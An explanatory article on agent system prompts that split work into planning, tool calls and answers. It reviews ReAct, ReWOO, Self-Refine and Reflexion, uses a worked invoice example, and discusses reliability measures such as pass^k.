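# System prompts that divide AI agents' work into planning, tool calls and final answers, with self-checks

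## How a system prompt divides an agent's work into planning, tool calls and answers

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's request arrives. The instructions for a chatbot may set a tone and a few limits. If the program can also query a database, run code or send an email, developers often include a procedure that specifies when to plan, how to call a tool, when to stop and answer, and what to check before each step.

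The language model in an agent is a program that continues a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on very large collections of text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one partly at random, so the same request can lead to different outputs on different runs. The model only produces output and "never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*.

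A tool is software that the developer offers to the model, and a tool specification is the description of it that the model receives. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses a weather service as its example. The specification contains the tool's name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool does, and two arguments, a location and a unit that must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Other software runs the query and sends back a tool result, such as 25 degrees, and the model can then write a sentence for the user. OpenAI explains that its software inserts the specifications into the system message, in a syntax that the model learned in training. The tool descriptions and the developer's instructions therefore reach the model as one text, and a careless description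 can presumably mislead it as easily as a careless instruction.

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs the tools and tracks the task's progress. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the arrangement as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" and notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties. For prompts of this kind, it is enough to define an agent narrowly, as a language model in a harness that lets it call tools repeatedly until a task is done.

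Any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). A developer who rewrites the system prompt and sees a better score learns something about the wording only if the model, the tools and the rest of the harness stayed the same.

### The agent loop

Nearly all such agents run on the same short loop:

```
record = system prompt + tool specifications + user's request
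repeat at most N times:
    output = model(record)              # generate
    append output to record
    if output contains a tool call:     # detect the mode
        result = run the tool
        append result to record
    else if output contains an answer:
        return the answer               # stop
stop and report that the task is unresolved
```

The model keeps no memory between passes, so the harness resends the whole record each time, with the latest tool result at the end. If the model outputs only planning text, with no tool call or final answer, the harness starts another pass. The finished record of reasoning, calls, results and answer is called the run's trajectory.

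Planning text can affect what happens next because it enters the record. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write each pass as two random draws. The model first produces a reasoning trace Z from its memory M and its latest observation O, and then an action A from the trace and the memory:

Z ~ P(Z | M, O), then A ~ π(A | Z, M)

The action depends on the trace, Z. An instruction to plan changes Z, which changes the odds of each possible action. Planning can therefore hurt as well as help, because a mistaken plan raises the odds of a mistaken tool call.

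Harnesses differ in how they distinguish tool calls from final answers and in how many passes they allow. Anthropic's interface labels each response with a reason for stopping, and the developer's code keeps looping as long as that reason is a tool call. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) capped the loop at ten passes in experiments on repeated runs. Anthropic also supplies a ready-made loop, but its *Tool runner (SDK)* recommends that developers write their own if they want a person to approve certain calls.

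### Three modes and two checks

A template is a reusable prompt that fixes what kinds of output the model may produce, in what order and in what format. The usual kinds, or modes, are planning, tool call and final answer, a division that goes back to ReAct, a text format from 2022. *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) includes a working template for a system that answers students' questions about feedback on their online courses. The system's tools search the textbook, calculate a grade or list the topics that a given week builds on. The prompt requires the model to put its reasoning, tool calls and final answer between separate opening and closing markers, and to stop after a call or an answer. It also forbids the model to write tool outputs, which makes sense because the model continues text, and a plausible but made-up result is a natural continuation of a tool call.

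The template below is invented for illustration and is shorter than one a company would deploy. It adds two reflection checks, which are instructions to the model to judge its own draft and revise it if the draft fails.

```
You answer questions about a company's invoices.
Label everything you write PLAN, CALL or ANSWER.

A system prompt can divide an agent's work into steps labeled PLAN, CALL and ANSWER. In PLAN, the agent lists the facts it needs and the tool that supplies each, and drafts every call and answer before giving it. In CALL, the agent writes one tool name with its arguments, and the software runs it. In ANSWER, the agent replies to the user, which ends the run.

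Under the system prompt, the agent checks each draft tool call before making it. The draft must serve the request and the plan, fit the tool's specification, and use values that agree with earlier tool results. If it fails any of these checks, the agent redrafts it.

Check before ANSWER: Does the draft answer the whole question?
Does every figure in it rest on a tool result? If not, return
to PLAN.
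```

Suppose the harness offers two tools. One takes an invoice number and returns an amount and a currency. The other converts an amount from one currency to another, and it accepts pounds, dollars and euros. A user wants the total of invoices 1041 and 1043 in euros, and the rate is 1.15 euros to the pound.

The model plans to look up both invoices, convert each amount to euros and add the two. It looks them up and gets £120 for invoice 1041 and £80 for invoice 1043. Next it drafts a call to convert 120 dollars into euros. The check before the call compares the draft with the lookup results, and the draft fails because the amounts are in pounds. The model rewrites the call with pounds, the harness runs it, and the result is €138.

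The model now drafts an answer that gives the total as €138. That figure comes from a tool result, but the draft fails the check before the answer because it covers only one of the two invoices in the question. The model then converts the remaining £80 into €92, adds the two amounts and answers with the correct total, €230.

### What the harness can enforce

Both mistakes in the example were correctly formatted. The conversion tool accepts dollars, so the faulty call met the specification, and the tool would have returned a believable number with no error message. The sum of €138 would have looked like any other answer. With templates of this kind, software can generally check an output's format fairly easily, but it is much harder for it to check whether the output makes sense.

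| Instruction in the template | What the harness can enforce | What stays with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label every output | Reject unlabelled text and ask again | Choosing the right mode |
| Plan before calling | Refuse a first call that no plan precedes | Making a sound plan |
| Fit the tool's specification | Allow only existing tools, required arguments and permitted values | Picking the true value among the permitted ones |
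| Check each draft | Demand some text headed as a check | Reaching the right verdict |
| Stop when the facts are complete | Cap the number of passes or the cost | Noticing that a fact is missing |

The controls in the middle column are mostly settings or a few lines of code. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which calls reliably follow the specification; without it, adherence is "best effort". Other settings require the model to call a tool, require a particular one, forbid tools or limit the model to a subset of them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists control over tools, permissions, cost limits and output for agents built on the company's coding product. The harness built by Fawzi and colleagues instead checks the model's text for invalid tools and skipped reasoning, sends the model an error notice with an instruction to fix the problem, and marks the question as unresolved after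 a set number of steps. They had also trained their small models on trajectories from a larger model, so the prompt alone does not explain how well those models keep to the format.

Developers can often choose whether to state a rule in the prompt or enforce it in code. The customer-service tests in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) include both kinds of rule. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. This error is external feedback, meaning evidence about correctness from outside the model, so an agent that misread the rule can try again. The airline's baggage allowance, which varies with membership and cabin class, appears only in the written policy. The booking tool accepts whatever number of bags the agent enters, so an agent that misreads the allowance gets no such feedback.

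A change to the conversion tool could move the dollar slip from one sort to the other. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows. If the tool took an invoice number instead of an amount and a currency, it would read the currency from the ledger, making the mistake impossible and a reflection check for it unnecessary. The missing invoice is harder to prevent through tool design, because which invoices matter depends on what the user wrote. A developer could still replace both tools with one that takes a list of invoice numbers and returns their total, but the model would have to fill in the list.

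### Consistency, correctness and reproducibility

The two checks in the template correspond to two properties, each of which is easiest to pin down by its questions.

*Tool-call consistency* means that a tool call is needed for the request, is a step the plan provides for, uses a tool name and arguments that the tool's specification allows, and contains values that match what earlier tools returned.

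*Answer consistency* means that the final answer covers everything the user wanted to know, that a tool result supports each statement in it, and that no tool result contradicts it.

These are working definitions, since the literature defines the categories in several ways. Fawzi and colleagues had a second model grade their system on "tool relevance" and "correctness". Tool relevance covers only whether the chosen tool suited the question. Wrong arguments count against correctness, so the dollar slip would be grouped with errors in the answer. In *MIRROR* (2025), a system of several cooperating models, the one that writes the answer scores its own draft from 1 to 10 for completeness, integration with the trajectory and clarity. The grading prompt in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (2025) tells the grader to fail an answer that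 contradicts the evidence, and to return "unsure" when it cannot establish whether an answer is true. Anthropic separates two checks for research agents, groundedness (whether sources support the claims), which the €138 draft would pass, and coverage (whether the key facts are all there), which it would fail.

A run can have both properties and still give a wrong answer. If a clerk entered invoice 1041 in the ledger as £120 when the customer owed £210, every call and the final €230 would be consistent, but the total would be wrong. A running agent can check only consistency from its own record because, unlike a benchmark, it has no answer key. In their benchmark, Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of a run with the state a correct run would have left, and also look for the required facts in the agent's messages to the user.

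Reproducibility is a separate property, the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same tool calls and answers. Many authors call this "consistency" too. Yagubyan uses two measures of it. "Tool sequence similarity" compares the order of tool names in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from one. "Argument consistency" compares the calls at the same position in each run, dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. Despite its name, it does not compare the arguments with the request or with earlier results.

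The invoice task shows how much the notions can differ. Suppose one run handles invoice 1041 first and another handles 1043 first, each making two lookups and then two conversions. The tool names line up exactly, so sequence similarity is 1. The lookups share no argument values, and each pair of conversions shares two out of four (from pounds, to euros), so argument consistency averages 0.25. Both runs answer €230 and pass every check. An agent that took the same steps every time and stopped at €138 would be perfectly reproducible, but its answer would be wrong.

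*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deliberately measures consistency separately from success. Its outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. The score is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and falls to 0 at p = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest for a user to predict. Reliability in the everyday sense requires both success and consistency.

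### pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. They introduced it for customer service and similar work, where a request such as a refund gets only one attempt. The older measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can run the tests on several candidate solutions and keep one that passes.

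If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k succeed with probability p^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 8:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

An agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of handling it correctly eight times out of eight (pass^8). Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is above 99.999%. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n recorded runs with c successes by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. A task with four successes in five runs has ten possible pairs of runs, six of which contain only successes, so its estimate for k = 2 is 0.6.

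The 43% figure is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its average on one attempt is still 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, and the average success rate alone doesn't show where. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 tasks in one group three times. Its pass^3 was 0.312 and its pass@3 was 0.542, so it solved 15 tasks every time, 11 only some of the time and 22 never. On another group of 18 tasks both figures were zero, so repeating its successes more reliably would not have helped there.

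Repetition also magnifies the benefit or harm of a reflection check. Suppose a hypothetical agent is right in 90% of runs, and a check repairs half of its wrong answers. If the check leaves every right answer alone, success rises to 95% and pass^8 rises from 43% to 66%. But a model that reviews its own work can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and doing so for one in every eighteen right answers would cancel the gain. If the agent is right in 99% of runs, the same check has fewer errors to repair, so changing about one in two hundred right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain. The same instruction could therefore help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, even if both followed it equally well.

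Measurements are needed to show whether real models behave like this, and whether planning instructions, output formats and enforcement in code each change results, and for which models.

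## 2022 to 2024: Reasoning, tool use and answers written in one text format

Before ReAct, developers had two separate ways of prompting a language model through a task with several steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. It works from memory, though, so it can make up a fact and then build on it. Other prompts had the model produce a string of actions, such as web searches or moves in a game, with no reasoning in between. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the two into one running text. (The name stands for reasoning and acting. Shunyu Yao also led the later *τ-bench* tests.)

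An agent usually picks each action from a fixed set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A text from L, called a thought, joins the record that the model reads at the next step, like the reasoning trace Z in the earlier formula. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no result.

### Thought, action, observation

For questions of fact, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. `Search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the entity's page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `Lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string. The model gives its final answer through the third action, `Finish[answer]`, which ends the run.

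Most of the prompt consists of worked examples, which are complete trajectories that the researchers wrote by hand. They used six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and found that adding more did not help. One of the six asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. In abridged form, it runs as follows:

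| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | A period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look it up | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search[High Plains] | The name covers two distinct regions |
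| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That is the answer | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

In the first thought the model makes a plan, in the second it notices a gap, and in the fourth it corrects a search that was too vague. It learns to do this from the examples, not from any rule in the prompt.

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code that reads the format:

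1. The code adds the label "Thought 1:" to the record and has the model continue. It cuts the output off if the model starts a line labelled "Observation 1:".
2. It splits the output at the label "Action 1:". If the label is missing, the code keeps the first line as the thought, adds the label itself and calls the model again for the action alone.
3. It runs the action and adds the result to the record as "Observation 1:".
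4. It moves on to the next number and stops at a Finish action. After seven steps without one, it submits an empty answer.

The cut-off in step 1 keeps the model from inventing a Wikipedia page and continuing as if it had read one. Willison (2023), in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, moved the format into a true system prompt with written instructions and a single example session. His code has no cut-off and relies on the prompt, which tells the model to write "PAUSE" after an action. In one sample run, he asked whether he had been to Madagascar. A search of his blog returned a post in which he had added a museum in Antananarivo to a website about small museums. The model then wrote its own observation line, which treated the listing as a visit, and answered yes. No tool result mentioned a visit, so the answer fails the test of answer consistency.

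Yao and colleagues used a looser format for ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does chores in a simulated house with commands such as `go to cabinet 1`. The model writes one line at a time, and any line can be a thought instead of a command. If a line starts with "think:", the code replies "OK." and leaves the game unchanged.

### Comparisons with reasoning alone and acting alone

Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on PaLM-540B, a large Google model. For the question sets, they made the comparison prompts by deleting lines from the same worked examples. Removing the thoughts left only actions and observations, while removing the actions and observations left ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. The other tests were FEVER, where the agent judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that meets listed requirements.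 All figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Reasoning only, majority vote of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct and majority vote combined | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |

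Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points on the two question sets, and on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning from memory. The gain was much larger in the ALFWorld game and the WebShop shopping task, where a run can take dozens of steps and the agent must keep track of what it has done. ReAct also beat agents that other researchers had trained specifically for these two tasks, which scored 37% in ALFWorld and 29.1% in WebShop. Expert humans scored 59.6% in WebShop.

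The ALFWorld figures overstate typical performance for both prompts, since each is the best of six results. Yao and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each type of chore and tried every ordered pair. ReAct averaged 57% over the six, with a low of 48%. The choice and order of two examples could therefore change the success rate by 23 points, nearly as much as the 26-point gap between the best ReAct prompt and the best acting-only prompt.

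The highest scores on the question sets came from using a rule in the harness to combine the two methods, without changing either prompt. On HotpotQA, the code ran ReAct first and fell back on a majority vote of reasoning-only samples if ReAct had no answer within the step limit. On FEVER, the reverse order scored higher. The code took the vote first and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the samples agreed.

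Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half of them with correct answers. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of ReAct's. In 47% of ReAct's failures the reasoning went wrong, often because the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The template had no step for getting out of such a loop. In another 23% of failures, the search returned nothing useful. Reflexion, a 2023 method, adds a written review of a failed attempt before the next try.

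The content of the thoughts mattered too, at least for PaLM. When the examples limited thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, leaving out where an object was likely to be or what to do next, the best ALFWorld result fell from 71% to 53%. In one failed game, the agent finished the chore after a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another.

Even in 2022, the benefit of ReAct prompting depended on the model. In results posted with the *ReAct Prompting* code, GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) but lower on FEVER (54% against 62.2%) and WebShop (35.8% against 40%).

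### Planning first and calling tools afterwards

ReAct's plan can change after every observation. Two designs from 2023 have the model write the whole plan at the start.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a forerunner of plan-first tool use, though it calls no tools. It replaces "Let's think step by step", a sentence commonly added to the end of a problem, with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. A longer version also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and numbers, and to take care with intermediate results. On six sets of maths problems, the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with the original sentence, 72.9% with the plan instruction and 76.7% with the longer version.

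In an error analysis of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the original sentence led to 12 answers with a missing step and the longer plan prompt led to 7. Both prompts led to 27 misreadings of the problem. A plan seems to help a model avoid skipping steps, but it does little when the model has misread the request. The plan also seems to matter more than the extra detail. An instruction to extract the variables first, with no mention of a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K, below the original sentence's 56.4%.

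These effects are fairly small compared with the gains possible from extra computation. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 70.7% with the original sentence and from 58.7% to 73.7% with a version of the longer prompt.

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", brings tools into a plan-first design. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, split the work among three modules. A Planner writes every step and every tool call before any tool runs. Workers run the calls. A Solver then reads the plan and all the results, and writes the answer. Because the Planner cannot know the results yet, it refers to them by placeholders such as #E1. A plan for the two invoices of the earlier example might contain these calls:

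```
#E1 = Lookup[1041]
#E2 = Lookup[1043]
#E3 = Convert[#E1 to EUR]
#E4 = Convert[#E2 to EUR]
#E5 = Calculator[#E3 + #E4]
```

The harness replaces #E1 with the lookup's result, so the model never copies the amount or currency and can't change pounds to dollars by mistake. But if the ledger showed that invoice 1050 had replaced invoice 1043, the plan would still use 1043.

The main attraction is cost. Developers pay by the token, a word or piece of a word, and a ReAct harness resends the whole record at every step. Let F be the length of the fixed prompt (instructions, examples and question), s the text that each step adds, k the number of steps, and f the Solver's shorter prompt. In simplified form, the counts of input tokens that Xu and colleagues derive are:

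ReAct: kF + s × k(k − 1)/2

ReWOO: F + f + ks

With a fixed prompt of 1,500 tokens, a Solver prompt of 200, and five steps of 150 tokens each, ReAct uses 9,000 input tokens and ReWOO uses 2,450. The gap widens with more steps because part of ReAct's total grows with the square of the number of steps.

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on gpt-3.5-turbo with the same tools. The last two columns show the average total number of tokens per question, including those used by tools built on language models.

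| Questions | Best prompt without tools | ReAct | ReWOO | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6% | 40.8% | 42.4% | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 80.6% | 59.4% | 66.6% | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 67.4% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 64.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics problems | 62.2% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 2,163 | 1,226 |
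| Sports facts | 68.0% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 1,720 | 854 |
| 2023 State of the Union address | 60.8% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens over the first six sets, all public benchmarks, and was more accurate on every one. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4%, which is roughly the relative gain; the gain in percentage points is 2.6. On general knowledge, grade-school maths and sports, the model did better with no tools (first column) than with either design. Adding more tools made results worse. Xu and colleagues examined 20 questions that ReWOO got right with two tools but wrong with seven. In 17 of them, the model had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a local business review site.

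ReWOO cannot look at its results as ReAct can, but it still did better, partly because bad results did more damage to ReAct. In a sample of 100 failures for each design on HotpotQA, 76 of ReAct's involved bad reasoning, against 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct would switch back and forth between tools, and in 18 of its failures it ran out of room in the prompt, which never happened to ReWOO. When Xu and colleagues made every tool return a message that it had found no evidence, ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO kept 13.2%. With every tool broken, ReWOO's right answers presumably came from the model's memory, so a developer who wants each answer to rest on a tool result would count them as failures.

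ReWOO had its own typical mistakes. Its plan might rely on a Wikipedia page for a person's age when the page does not give it. In 11 of the 100 failures, the Solver reached the wrong conclusion from sound evidence, compared with 3 for ReAct. The design also works poorly for tasks like ALFWorld. If an agent has to find a vase and put it in a safe, in a room with a dozen shelves and several drawers and cabinets, a plan written in advance would have to list every place the vase could be. Xu and colleagues accept that this is impractical. A plan-first template therefore seems best suited to work where the developer can predict what kind of result each tool call will return.

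### Moving the reasoning, replacing it and changing the examples

Yao and colleagues credited ReAct's results to reasoning interleaved with action. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested that explanation in ALFWorld by rewriting only the worked examples. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct on all 134 games, but limited GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to 60 games to save money.

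Six of their variants changed the thoughts in the examples:

- **Reasoning at the start**: all the thoughts from an example go into one block before the first action.
- **Reasoning at the start, anonymised**: the same block, with "the object" and "the desired location" in place of names.
- **Placebo**: the thoughts become a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task.
- **Reversed order**: each thought lists its subtasks backwards.
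- **Failures**: the examples contain two invalid actions, to which the game replies that nothing happens, and no guidance on what to do next.
- **Failures explained**: a thought after each invalid action gives the reason it failed.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
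| Reasoning at the start, anonymised | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

All three GPT models gained between 17 and 20 points when the reasoning came first. Only the position of the reasoning changed. Unlike in ReWOO, the agent still saw the result of each action before choosing the next. For these models, then, the problem was stopping to think between actions. Doing so may have made it harder for them to return to the game's strict syntax. Verma and colleagues found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid, as were 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

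The placebo results also count against the original explanation. When an empty phrase replaced real guidance, the two GPT-3.5 models did about as well, and GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts.

Claude 3 Opus does not fit that conclusion. It did best with the original format, at 56.6%, and fell to 30% with the placebo. Verma and colleagues acknowledge the decline but write that performance improved or held steady under weaker or irrelevant guidance, which is true only of the GPT models. With 60 games, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about nine points. Opus's drop from 34 successful games to 18 is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that the placebo helped GPT-4, which rose from 14 successful games to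 22, is weaker. Opus's small drop when the reasoning moved to the start could easily be noise. The results support only the narrower claim that the content of the thoughts mattered a good deal to Opus, as it had to PaLM, and seemingly little to GPT-3.5.

The rest of the experiment changed how closely the examples resembled the task. Yao's original published code reads the type of chore from the name of the game file and picks two worked examples of that type, so an agent that has to heat an egg sees two complete runs of heating something. A deployed agent has no such file name, so its developer would have to predict the kinds of request or find another way to match examples to them.

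| Success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples of the same chore (original) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Same chore, synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Same chore, different goal location and some pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Same chore, shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
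| One example of each of the six chores | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One example of the same chore, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Two examples of another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The last row has the clearest result in the study. With no example of the right chore in the prompt, every model, including Opus, failed nearly every time, even though the chores share most of their actions. A single matching example was enough for Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and six examples did no clear harm as long as one matched. (Verma and colleagues put the matching one last, where it worked best.) Moving the reasoning to the start did not remove the need for matching examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 46.6% that way with matching examples and 10.4% without.

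Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models copy from similar examples and do not reason. Part of the result may instead arise because the examples show the model which commands exist. If a prompt never shows the command for switching on a desk lamp, the model has to guess it. But missing commands can't explain the whole result. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct had to put an object somewhere after seeing examples in which someone heated an object and then put it somewhere. The examples contained every command it needed, and its success rate still fell from 18% to zero. When the examples showed putting down one object and the task was to put down two, it fell from 52% to 9%.

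The synonym test suggests more literal copying. Verma and colleagues changed 36 names in the examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard" and "microwave" to "oven", but kept the old names in the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6%, perhaps because it kept using names that the game did not recognise, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Opus handled the change. Developers' worked examples should use exactly the tool names and argument values that the live system accepts, and should cover each kind of request the agent will get.

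### Whether interleaving still matters

All of these models are old. Verma and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2024, and PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are older still. A prompt template can also work much worse with one model than with another. GPT-4 scored 23.3% in ALFWorld with the original prompt, far below the 78.4% that Yao reported for GPT-3. A team that deploys an agent today can use the same experimental method but can't assume it will get similar success rates.

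There is little later evidence on interleaving itself, considering how influential it has been. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) returned to the question in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, but this is a journal version of the 2024 study, not an independent check. In the same year, developers measured gains from having newer models plan and reflect between tool calls, which suggests that reasoning between actions can still help. DAIR.AI, which runs courses on AI, argues in a note on *ReAct* that almost every agent loop still follows ReAct's pattern, but that models now interleave on their own, so a modern harness should stop imposing it. This is a teacher's opinion rather than an experimental result, though it fits with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to reason without being told to.

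Early experiments already suggested that training could change how well these methods worked. Yao and colleagues also tried ReAct on two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. As a prompt, it did worse on HotpotQA than answering directly, reasoning alone or acting alone. They then trained both models further on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers. ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter one with any of the four prompts. Xu and colleagues similarly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of GPT-3.5's successful plans. As ReWOO's Planner, it roughly matched GPT-3.5, a model some 25 times larger.

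## 2023 to 2024: Asking the model to review its own work

ReAct agents have no fixed step for reviewing their work. Three methods from spring 2023 added one. In all three, the model criticises an output and tries again, but the criticism is based on different evidence. Self-Refine uses only the request and the draft, Reflexion uses a verdict on a finished attempt, and CRITIC uses new tool results.

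### Self-Refine: criticism from the same model

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model throughout, with a separate prompt for drafting, criticising and rewriting:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The harness sends the request and the draft back with a feedback prompt. The worked examples in this prompt show criticism that points to particular phrases and proposes a change.
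3. The harness sends back the request, the earlier drafts and the criticism, and the model writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, up to a maximum of four rounds.

In one example, the first draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Without running or timing the program, the model generates feedback that the code is slow and could use the formula N(N + 1)/2 instead. The next draft uses the formula.

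The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined replies in conversation 74.6% of the time. When GPT-4 had to include up to 30 given concepts in a text, the share it included rose from 15% to 45%. But on the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve.

Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths solutions was that everything looked good. About 75% of the solutions were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When the model received outside feedback on which answers were wrong, the gain on maths rose to more than five points.

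### Reflexion: a written lesson after a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) restarts the whole task after a failed attempt, whereas Self-Refine edits a draft. It divides the work among an Actor, often a ReAct agent, that attempts the task; an Evaluator that judges the trajectory; and a Self-Reflection model that reads a failed trajectory and writes a short lesson. The harness then resets the task and adds the lesson to the Actor's prompt. It keeps at most the last three lessons because the prompt has limited room.

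One chore in the ALFWorld game was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood. It then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch one on. In its lesson, the agent blamed the order of its search, which was not really the mistake, but it also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight there and finished the chore.

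The Evaluator's evidence depended on the task. ALFWorld reports only whether a chore is complete, so the code triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 games. That was 22 points better than a ReAct agent that got the same restarts but no lessons, so the improvement didn't come from extra attempts alone. It is still a pass@k result, and the method needs a task that the harness can reset. The method also failed on the WebShop shopping task, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because neither the scores nor the lessons showed signs of improving.

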